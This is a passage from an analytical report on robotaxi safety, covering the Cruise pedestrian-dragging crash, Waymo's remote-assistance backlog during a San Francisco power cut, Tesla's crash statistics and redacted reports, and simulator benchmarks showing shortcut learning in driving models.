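The woman survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled. Exponent found that the taxi could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Tracking her exact position may be unrealistic, but a driver can tell without it that someone hit by a car in the next lane may land in the road ahead. Exponent thought at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

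### Why the fallback made things worse

After the impact, the taxi tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over. This is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. The software chose this fallback based on an incorrect assessment of what had happened.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three mistakes from Exponent's report. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. Koopman says the car's body blocked much of the laser sensors' view of her at the moment of impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't identify them. Exponent found no hardware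 or software fault, so the system seems to have worked as built. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

The taxi eventually stopped because its software detected a wheel slipping, although it didn't recognise that the wheel was spinning against the woman's body. Without this check, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check was more robust than the pull-over because it only had to detect that something was wrong with the car's motion.

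Remote staff couldn't prevent the dragging, because the taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. It was already pulling over by the time they connected. One of them later described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, but the staff received this information, which the software lacked, too late to help.

Koopman argues that after such an impact the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before it moved. This would have prevented the dragging if the staff had reviewed the video properly. But a car that waits in its lane after every light knock will block traffic, and on a fast road another vehicle may hit it. Waymo says in its letter that its cars pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from remote staff, but it doesn't describe how the cars first check that nobody is trapped underneath.

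### What Cruise disclosed, and its closure

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise tried to show regulators the full video but didn't mention the dragging, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. On 24 October California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, but it hadn't interviewed any regulators.

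The crash also drew attention to how often remote staff helped Cruise's cars. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote on the forum Hacker News that staff were assisting the cars 2 to 4% of the time. The company also confirmed to CNBC that its cars relied on human help every four to five miles. The second figure makes the cars sound much more dependent on people, but the two are compatible. At an average of 10 mph, a car takes 27 minutes to drive 4.5 miles, and about 50 seconds of help would be 3% of that time.

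Gary Marcus noted in *Rethinking "driverless cars"* that Cruise had more support staff than vehicles. A taxi fleet also needs people to recover, clean and charge the cars, so this doesn't mean that every car had a remote driver.

Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved what remained into its work on driver assistance. In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, the blogger strangecosmos infers from the closure that GM didn't think it had solved self-driving. That is probably right, but Cruise had also lost its California permits and its regulators' trust, so the closure is weak evidence of how well its cars drove.

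### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo taxis that stopped at dead traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of junctions, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may occasionally request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. During the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but requests rose sharply and a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledged that the delayed answers added to congestion.

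Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or stranded cars, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings. Even with a high success rate, the cars that got stuck could have caused serious jams. For example, if cars had got stuck on 100 further attempts, the success rate would have been 98.6%, but 100 stationary cars can block many junctions.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith considered other possible causes, including a mobile network failure and cars that rejected all the advice they received. He also suggested that the company might have been unable to manage so many requests at once, and Waymo's account supports this. Smith noticed that some taxis were blocking others. The order in which requests are answered then matters, because a car at the back can't move until the one in front does. He suspects that a system that treats every car separately will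 handle this badly.

Waymo eventually paused the service and instructed its cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It began updating the whole fleet to give cars information about regional power cuts and help them cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights were out. It promised better emergency plans and more training for police and firefighters.

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calls them a debugging feature that should have become unnecessary before large-scale deployment. Making fewer requests will shorten the queue, but it also removes a check on the cars' decisions. Little is lost if the agents nearly always agreed with the cars, but if they often prevented mistakes, the cars now have to avoid those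 mistakes by themselves. Waymo hasn't said how often the agents disagreed with the cars.

### Why many cars needing help at once is different

Remote assistance is economical because cars seldom need help at the same moment, so a small group of people can serve a large fleet. In a power cut, all the cars in the area have the same problem at once, and the group can be too small to help them all.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose 70 agents serve 3,000 cars, each car needs help once an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. On average, 25 agents are busy. If the requests are independent, more than 40 will rarely be busy at once, so 70 seems more than enough.

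Now suppose the power fails in a city with 1,000 of these cars, and each needs an answer after every six minutes of driving. They could send 10,000 requests an hour, and the 2,000 cars elsewhere another 2,000, but the 70 agents can answer only 8,400, so a queue builds up. If the cars wait where they are, the queue levels off once each answer takes a little over three minutes, because a waiting car sends no new requests. By then, about 350 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment. In reality, the stationary cars would also block the traffic behind them and make the scenes harder for agents to interpret.

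Doubling the staff to 140 would clear this queue, but on a normal day more than 100 of them would be idle. A company could instead make its cars need less help, as Waymo is trying to do, or take cars off the road before the queue grows. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available taxis if necessary.

Waymo's update is aimed at power cuts, but another event could produce a similar surge. Brooks asks what would happen after a large earthquake, which could also disable the mobile network and leave remote staff unable to reach the cars. Waymo has four remote assistance centres and can transfer work between them if one fails, but this doesn't help if the cars have no connection. Perhaps hundreds of them would then have to find somewhere to stop in the same few streets without help.

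### How many people help Waymo's cars

In February 2026 Waymo told Markey that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one agent per 43 cars. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The US staff include a specialist team that handles crashes and deals with the police. If the number of agents hadn't changed by November, when Waymo recalled 4,488 cars, there would have been one for every 64 cars. Waymo says, however, that its cars now need help less often per mile.

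These figures cover only remote assistance. Brooks describes an app called Honk, through which Waymo pays people about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

The February figures also put an upper limit on how much help the cars could have been getting. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week. That is at most 10.6 seconds of agent time per mile. At an average speed of 15 mph, a mile takes four minutes, so agents could have been helping for no more than about 4% of the driving time. The true share must be lower, since agents also wait between requests.

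This is strong evidence against the idea that people are secretly driving Waymo's cars or constantly watching each one. But it doesn't show that the cars rarely need help, because the same staff could answer one request per mile if a typical request takes ten seconds. Nor does it show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did, because Cruise's figure of 2 to 4% is within the limit.

### Driverless or remotely assisted

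Marcus argues that cars like these are "remotely-assisted" rather than truly self-driving. He calls this "basically just driver assist, but with the assistant outside the car". In a 2025 interview quoted by strangecosmos, Andrej Karpathy similarly said that the companies had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", but he added that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

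Waymo replies that its software performs the whole dynamic driving task, even while a car waits for advice. Agents don't watch the cars, and the cars avoid collisions without them. In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance, and TÜV SÜD confirmed that the practice followed an industry guideline that distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving.

Waymo is right that this differs from ordinary driver assistance. At Level 2 the driver has to spot the software's mistakes, whereas a Waymo car has to recognise when it needs help. This is difficult in an open environment, and a car that couldn't do it would crash or get stuck without requesting help. Since advice takes seconds to arrive, Waymo's low crash rate must depend mostly on the software's driving.

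Marcus has a stronger case about completing trips. A car could avoid every collision by itself and still need a person to get it past a badly parked lorry. He is also right that the published comparisons with human drivers measure the cars and their remote staff together. During the power cut, some cars neither continued nor got out of the way when help was slow.

Smith thinks this behaviour could affect a car's level of automation. If a car awaiting advice keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would call it Level 4. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks Level 3 is arguably more appropriate. Level 3 doesn't fit well, though, because Waymo's agents can't take over the driving, and J3016 accepts some stops in the lane. Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition.

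Better data would settle much of this disagreement. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests isn't material to how well its software performs. The raw number could mislead, since a car programmed to be cautious may send many requests that it then resolves without help. But that is a reason to publish more detail, beginning with how many requests per mile staff answer and how often their answers change what the car does.

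Knowing what the car would have done without an answer would be even more informative. Waymo could estimate this by replaying recorded requests in simulation and withholding the agent's reply. If the car nearly always continued safely or parked out of the way, the staff would mainly be making the service faster, and "driverless" would be a fair description. If it often blocked a lane or made a dangerous move, Marcus's term would be more accurate. The companies would also need to report the longest waits for an answer, because a yearly average would hide a day like 20 December.

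Companies may eventually have to publish some of this. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, and the Office of Senator Markey (2026) announced a bill that would include reporting requirements.

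## Tesla's move from supervised driving to cars without a monitor

Waymo started with driverless cars on a limited set of streets and then added more streets, while Tesla started with software that its customers could use on almost any road as long as they supervised it. In January 2026 Tesla began running taxis with nobody on board to correct them. Its cars have driven far more miles with supervision than without, but the supervised miles are poor evidence of how the taxis will perform unsupervised.

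### Cameras, one network and few maps

Tesla's cars rely on cameras. Boshouwers explains in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, decided early on that radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) were unnecessary and too expensive. Tesla's software therefore has to infer distance from images, which low sun, fog or a white lorry against a bright sky can make harder. Waymo's cars use radar and lidar as well as cameras, so they can check one kind of sensor against another.

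The two companies also build their software differently. In a conventional system, separate parts detect objects, predict their movements and choose a path, and engineers can add explicit rules, such as Waymo's rule against blocking buses. Tesla trains a network end to end to turn camera images into driving decisions, largely by having it imitate recorded driving. The network can learn from situations that nobody identified in advance, but engineers can't easily find the part responsible for a mistake. To fix one, they mostly have to add examples and retrain the network, which may change how it drives in other situations.

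Tesla also makes little use of detailed maps, so its cars should be able to drive on streets that nobody has surveyed. Its software learns from customers' driving. Tesla says it has over three million cars in the US, which people drive by hand for more than 30 billion miles a year. If robustness comes from broad experience, this data should prepare the software for rare situations better than data from a few thousand taxis could.

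The known crashes don't settle the argument about sensors. A Tesla taxi in Austin hit a metal chain across a car park entrance in September 2025, and another did the same in Dallas eight months later. Thin objects are hard to locate from images, so this may be a weakness of cameras. However, Waymo's cars have extra sensors, and CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* mentions that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 of them in 2025 because they could run into chains and gates.

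### From customers' cars to driverless taxis

Customers who use Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's Level 2 system, supervise it themselves. Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitors usually sat in the front passenger seat and could override the software. Tesla first tested empty cars in December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla needs to come through on this one Robotaxi metric, analyst says*. Tesla counts its driverless miles from 22 January 2026.

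Tesla's robotaxi service has expanded more slowly than Musk predicted. He told investors that it would reach half of the US population by the end of 2025, according to Jacobs in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. When the year ended, it ran only in Austin and, with human drivers, in the San Francisco Bay Area.

By 2 December 2026 the fleet had more than 1,300 cars, according to a crowd-sourced count that Kothari cites in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla doesn't publish the number, and NHTSA estimated it at about 1,000 in October. Some are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, which began carrying the public in Austin on 3 September. Tesla runs cars without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. State rules still require a safety driver in the Bay Area.

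Tesla had counted 380,000 driverless miles by late July and one million by 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reports 3.11 million by 18 October, citing Tesla's new safety page. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that it didn't say whether these include miles with a monitor. They probably do, because the fleet was adding about 330,000 driverless miles a week in September and early October, and would have needed to average over a million a week after that to reach 10 million by December.

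About two-thirds of the 3.11 million miles were in Austin. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), Tesla had only about seven active cars in Dallas and three in Houston in June, all confined to small areas. The driverless service has also stayed off motorways. So far it has grown rather like Waymo's, one restricted area at a time, and it doesn't yet show that Tesla's software can drive almost anywhere without supervision.

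### What supervised miles measure

Tesla publishes crash rates for customers who use FSD. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* gives their rate as one major collision per 2.9 million miles, compared with one per 505,000 miles for the average US driver. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint.

These rates describe the software and the driver together. Suppose the software makes $e$ mistakes per mile that would cause a crash if nobody intervened, and the driver catches a share $c$ of them. The crash rate from these mistakes is

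$$e(1-c)$$

A supervised rate of one crash per 2.9 million miles could come from software that would crash every 2.9 million miles on its own, with a driver who never prevents a crash. It could also come from software that would crash every 29,000 miles on its own, with a driver who prevents 99% of those crashes. Without a driver, the first would crash as often as before, and the second would crash a hundred times as often. We can't tell from the supervised crash rate which of them Tesla has, and more supervised miles would only give a more precise rate for the software and driver together.

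Records of when drivers intervened would help, but drivers also take over because they are nervous or want a different lane. Tesla would have to work out which interventions prevented a crash, for example by simulating them.

Tesla considers manually driven Teslas the most valid comparison for FSD because the cars and recording equipment are the same. This comparison addresses the objection that Teslas are newer than the average car. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and they may turn it off when the road gets difficult. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active within five seconds of the impact. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving, although NHTSA's reporting rules would still cover it if it was serious enough.

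The mix of roads matters too. To take invented rates, suppose supervised cars have 0.2 major collisions per million miles on motorways and 0.6 in cities. If 20% of the miles are in cities, the overall rate is

$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

If customers use FSD more in town and the city share rises to 50%, the overall rate increases by 43% to 0.40, even though the software and its drivers are no worse on either kind of road.

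The city share of FSD miles rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an investment newsletter critical of Tesla. With the invented rates above, this shift would raise the overall collision rate by about 7%. Even if every collision happened in a city, the increase would be only 17% (42/36 ≈ 1.17), so a larger rise would need another explanation.

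### One crash per 57,000 miles

The taxis had a poor reputation for safety in early 2026. Tesla had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA by January, and outsiders estimated from its published mileage that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash per 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) and others compared this with Tesla's own figure for human drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and concluded that the taxis crashed four times as often as people. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) lists other figures for human drivers, which give ratios from 3.5 to about nine.

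| Who was driving | Miles per crash | What counts as a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla taxis with monitors, to January 2026 | 57,000 | Anything Tesla had to report to NHTSA |
| Waymo taxis, to 2025 | 98,600 | Anything Waymo had to report to NHTSA |
| People, police records | 500,000 | Crashes recorded by the police |
| People, adjusted | 200,000 | The same, plus an estimate of unreported crashes |
| People, Tesla's estimate | 229,000 | "Minor collisions" as Tesla defines them |

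Tesla infers how often human drivers have minor collisions from how often they have major ones. It estimates American drivers' rate of major collisions from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car had to be towed, then multiplies this by the ratio of minor to major collisions among Teslas that people drive by hand. The figure therefore depends on what Tesla's equipment registers as a minor collision, and on the assumption that other drivers have the same ratio.

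The taxi figure comes from a different kind of count. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to report a crash, regardless of fault, if its driverless system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash caused an injury or certain property damage, among other criteria. In the accounts EVWire collected of the first 17 crashes, several taxis were standing still when a car, scooter, bus or pedicab touched them. The average speed was 5.9 mph. As with Waymo's minor collisions, human crash figures leave out many such bumps. The taxis also drove only on city streets, whereas the human figures are national averages that include motorways.

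Waymo's record shows how misleading this comparison is. Jacobs reports in *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin* that NHTSA's records list 1,267 Waymo crashes over about 125 million miles. By the same reasoning, Waymo's cars would be more than twice as dangerous as human drivers, although they have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo is fairer, since both report to NHTSA. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have had about 8 crashes in 800,000 miles instead of 14, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The true gap may be wider, because Waymo filed most of its reports before June 2025, when NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. This is some evidence that Tesla's taxis crashed more often than Waymo's, but it doesn't show how either compares with human drivers.

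Tesla's cars also had monitors, whereas Waymo's had nobody on board. Suppose Tesla's software caused 4 of the 14 crashes, and the monitors prevented 90% of the crashes it would otherwise have caused. Without monitors, the software would have caused 40 crashes, bringing the total to 50, or one per 16,000 miles. If the monitors prevented none, the rate would still be one per 57,000 miles. Tesla hasn't published how often the monitors intervened.

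### The record without a monitor

In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the driverless taxis had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Even if we accept the claim, it proves little. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of notable incidents is

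$$\frac{3}{380{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{127{,}000}$$

or one per 127,000 miles. This bound is worse than Tesla's human figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles. A fleet exactly as good as that human average would have about a 19% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a collision.

The claim is also hard to check because "notable" has no standard meaning. Tesla had already told NHTSA about a crash in Houston in May, in which a remote operator drove a car into a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla presumably didn't count this crash as notable. If the word covers only serious crashes, the right comparison is with the rate of serious crashes among human drivers, which is much lower than their overall crash rate, so 380,000 miles is even weaker evidence.

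Tesla's October safety report is more useful because it specifies which outcomes Tesla counted. Over 3.11 million driverless miles, Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag deployments and just over 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

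If the count is right, the injury result is fairly strong evidence. With no injury crashes counted, the upper bound is 3, compared with the 9.1 expected of human drivers, so the taxis' rate would be at least 67% lower. Tesla's estimate of the human rate, about 2.9 per million miles, also seems reasonable. It lies between Waymo's benchmark for Austin (3.25) and the rate based on IIHS data, corrected for unreported crashes (2.09). If the lower rate applied to all the miles, the reduction would still be at least 54%. The airbag result is weaker, and the pedestrian and cyclist result is almost no evidence, since human drivers would have about an even chance of hitting none over that distance.

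Tesla's count of zero injury crashes may be wrong. Motorhead, a newsletter with an investor's point of view, counts 24 driverless crashes through September in NHTSA's file, including one in which somebody went to hospital. Tesla may define injury crashes differently, but the two counts need reconciling. With one injury crash, the upper bound rises to 4.7, still well below 9.1.

The taxis drove in easy conditions. They ran mostly between 6 am and 10 pm, on slower streets, and only 113,000 of their 3.11 million miles were in rain. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* puts the median speed just before impact at 1 mph across all 43 of Tesla's taxi crash reports, with and without monitors. The highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Slow cars seldom hurt anyone, so if Tesla's benchmark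 includes people driving on faster roads nearby, the comparison makes the taxis look safer than it should. The 3.11 million miles are also only about 1% of the distance the taxis would need to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Removing the monitors doesn't seem to have caused a sharp rise in crashes. The fleet had driven roughly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September, so 24 crashes would be about one per 83,000 miles, a lower rate than with monitors. This is evidence against the worst possibility, that monitors had been preventing most crashes. But Tesla may have improved the software in the meantime, and it chose which cars and streets were ready for driverless service.

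The cars still made some mistakes that a careful person would avoid. In August a Cybercab with a monitor on board drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a car park. In September another, with a passenger inside, drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb.

Tesla is also about to release a new version of the software, FSD v15, which has roughly ten times as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), according to Teslarati. It may well drive better, but the 3.11 million miles will be evidence about the previous version.

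### Remote drivers and redacted reports

Tesla allows remote staff to drive its cars at low speed. In July 2025 a taxi in Austin wouldn't move forward, and the monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove an Austin car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that neither car had passengers. In the Houston crash, the operator was trying to get the car out of a dead-end street, and Electrek reports no injuries. Motorhead reports five crashes with remote drivers by November.

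Tesla told lawmakers that remote driving lets it "promptly move a vehicle that may be in a compromising position" without waiting for emergency services or its own field staff (*Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, 2026). This is a reasonable purpose, since a stranded car can be dangerous, and Waymo's 2 mph tool has much the same one.

Because the crash reports cover only crashes, every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. To judge how risky remote driving is, we would also need to know how often operators take over without hitting anything, which Tesla doesn't disclose. The crashes show that the software sometimes got stuck and that the person who took over could make the situation worse.

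The public learned these details only in May 2026. NHTSA lets companies ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of the crash. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that Tesla was the only driverless operator to withhold every account. Tesla argued that publishing them would harm it financially. The first 17 accounts it released showed that its software wasn't at fault in most of the crashes. The redactions had therefore hidden both the mistakes of Tesla's remote staff and information in Tesla's favour.

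Tesla still withholds the accounts of some crashes with a driver at the wheel. Four Cybercabs with test drivers crashed in September, one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Two of the crashes caused minor injuries, and all four accounts are redacted. In November, Hill and Parkinson identified three more deadly crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was reportedly engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*), and also found that redactions limited what the public could learn. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, so these reports can't show whether the software or the driver caused the crash.

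The number of these reports isn't directly comparable with the number for the taxis either. For Level 2 systems, NHTSA requires a report only if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It doesn't adjust either count for miles driven. It also warns that carmakers whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because they hear about more of them. This probably makes Tesla look worse than rivals whose cars transmit less.

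### Open federal inquiries

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into whether FSD breaks traffic laws, for instance by running red lights or driving in the wrong lane. Within a day of the Cybercab's launch in September 2026, it also opened an audit of how Tesla had certified a car without pedals or a steering wheel. Tesla had certified the car itself instead of seeking an exemption from the federal standards. The company responded that the Cybercab is "engineered to be the safest car on the road", according to Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, quoted in Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, thinks no reasonable reading of the standards would allow the car. This dispute is about the car's equipment and provides no evidence of how well the software drives.

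In a third case, NHTSA began on 9 October to consider a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* reports that this isn't yet a formal investigation and that a decision is due around 21 January 2027. The evidence so far is three social media videos and four incidents counted by NHTSA, with no crashes or injuries.

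Tesla could answer this complaint by using the cars' speed records to publish how often they pass through active school zones and how often they exceed the limit there. A clean injury record wouldn't be enough, because a taxi that passes a school too fast will usually hit nobody.

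## Tests of driving models and household robots in scenes they have not seen

Crash reports and recalls seldom show exactly why a system failed, because the place, the traffic and the software all vary at once. Researchers can separate these causes by testing the same system in a familiar scene and in an altered version of it. They test driving models this way mainly in simulators. The driving models in this section are research models, not the systems that carry passengers, so their failure rates don't show how often Waymo's or Tesla's taxis fail. The household robots are also at an early stage, but many of their tests took place in real rooms.

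### Familiar and altered routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, University of Tübingen, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in CARLA, a simulator that many driving researchers use. The tests were closed-loop, meaning a model's own steering and braking determine what it sees next, so a small error can grow into a crash. In a test on recorded video, by contrast, the car follows the recorded path whatever the model outputs.

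The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road, starting point and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation of a kind the models were trained on. The other changes one thing about it, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal or a familiar obstacle with an unfamiliar one. There are 17 new kinds of situation, which developers may not use for training. If a model does worse on the altered route, the alteration is the likely cause. Each model drove the routes three times with different random seeds, and the table gives the averages.

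| Model | What it receives | Success, familiar routes | Success, altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
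| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |

Gerstenecker and colleagues report an average relative fall in success of 22.8%, which is the mean of the last column. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper on driving models, gives the formula as the difference between the two success rates divided by the rate on familiar routes. The average success rate fell by about 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%.

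Failures increased more sharply than might be expected from either figure. The average failure rate nearly doubled, from about 22% to 42%, for the four models that handled the familiar routes best (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0). A model can also have a small relative fall and still drive badly. Orion's was the smallest, but it failed on more than half of the altered routes.

The altered routes were possible to drive. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 97% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the altered ones. However, Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations, so this result doesn't show that written rules generalise better than learned ones.

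We also can't convert these results into a failure rate per mile, because every route contains a deliberately difficult situation. Gerstenecker and colleagues consider robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. It may not even be necessary, since a model trained on real video could fail in CARLA simply because the simulated town looks artificial.

### Shortcuts in place of concepts

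How far performance fell depended on what the altered scene required the models to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues compared the four stronger models using a score that combined the success rate with a driving score that penalises infractions. The combined score fell by 54% on average where a model had to do something it had rarely seen in training, such as wait in front of a completely blocked road. It fell by 34% where the model had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by only 7% where it had to slow down or stop. The models did best with changes they should have ignored, such as a crowd standing on the pavement.

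The roadworks scenes suggest what the models had learned. PlanT 2.0 scored a perfect 100 at standard roadworks, but zero when the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign, even though the simulator still gave it the objects' positions. When they put a single mailbox on the centre line, clear of its path, it swerved as it would for roadworks. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to small objects arranged like cones, whether or not anything was in the way. TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign instead, and its score fell from an already low 33 to zero when the sign was removed.

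Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. A model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data, which works only as long as the two occur together. In standard CARLA, roadworks always come with the same signs and cones, so a model can do well there without learning that a car can't drive through solid objects.

The most extreme test put a wall across the road, and in four of its five versions the wall showed a full-size picture of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo, which uses one camera, planned a path along the road in the picture. TransFuser++ also drove into the wall, even though it has lidar as well as a camera.

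Other scenes involved people. In one, a small group of pedestrians walked along the car's lane, and the car should have followed slowly or overtaken them with plenty of room. SimLingo collided in 87% of these runs. It also generates text descriptions of its driving, which often mentioned following a car or a cyclist that wasn't there.

Some lost points were for mistakes that were not dangerous. With stickers or snow on stop signs, SimLingo's stopping infractions rose from 6% to 33% of the scenes. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far back from the line, which CARLA penalises.

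### Adding rare events to the training data

If uniform training data cause these shortcuts, adding unusual scenes should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OpenLongTail* with Alpamayo R1, a research model that reasons in language about a scene and plans a path through it. The model comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, where some of the researchers work.

Their simulator, AlpaSim, rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions. When the simulated car leaves the recorded path, AlpaSim draws what the car's cameras would see from the new position. The test set had 53 rare events, including unusual vehicles, cyclists, work zones and complex intersections. Each model attempted every event twice.

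| Additional training | Collision rate | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 0.534 |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 11.1% | 0.716 |
| The same, plus NVIDIA's rare events | 0% | 0.764 |
| The same, plus rare events from Waymo's public data | 5.6% | 0.736 |

Without further training, the model collided in 58.8% of the tests. Most of the improvement came from training on 10,000 randomly chosen drives, before the researchers deliberately added rare events. A random sample may include a few unusual scenes, but the extra training may also have adapted the model to the test's cameras and format. If so, the original collision rate partly reflects a poor match between the model and the test, as well as difficulty with rare events.

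The benefit of the rare events themselves is uncertain because the sample seems to be small. The published percentages fit 18 results (17 for the original model), not 53 events or 106 runs. The 18 are made up of eight complex intersections, six unusual vehicles, two cyclists and two work zones. If so, the collision counts in the table are 10 of 17, 2 of 18, 0 of 18 and 1 of 18. The first improvement is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the difference between two collisions and none could easily be chance. Zero collisions in 18 runs is also consistent with a true collision rate as high as 15%.

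Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the return of collisions to the content of the Waymo data. NVIDIA's set had 671 examples in which cones or closures override the lane markings, and 62 in which a worker or police officer directs traffic. Waymo's had 52 of the first kind and none of the second. The explanation is sensible, since examples of ordinary intersections won't teach a model to obey hand signals, but the increase may be only one collision.

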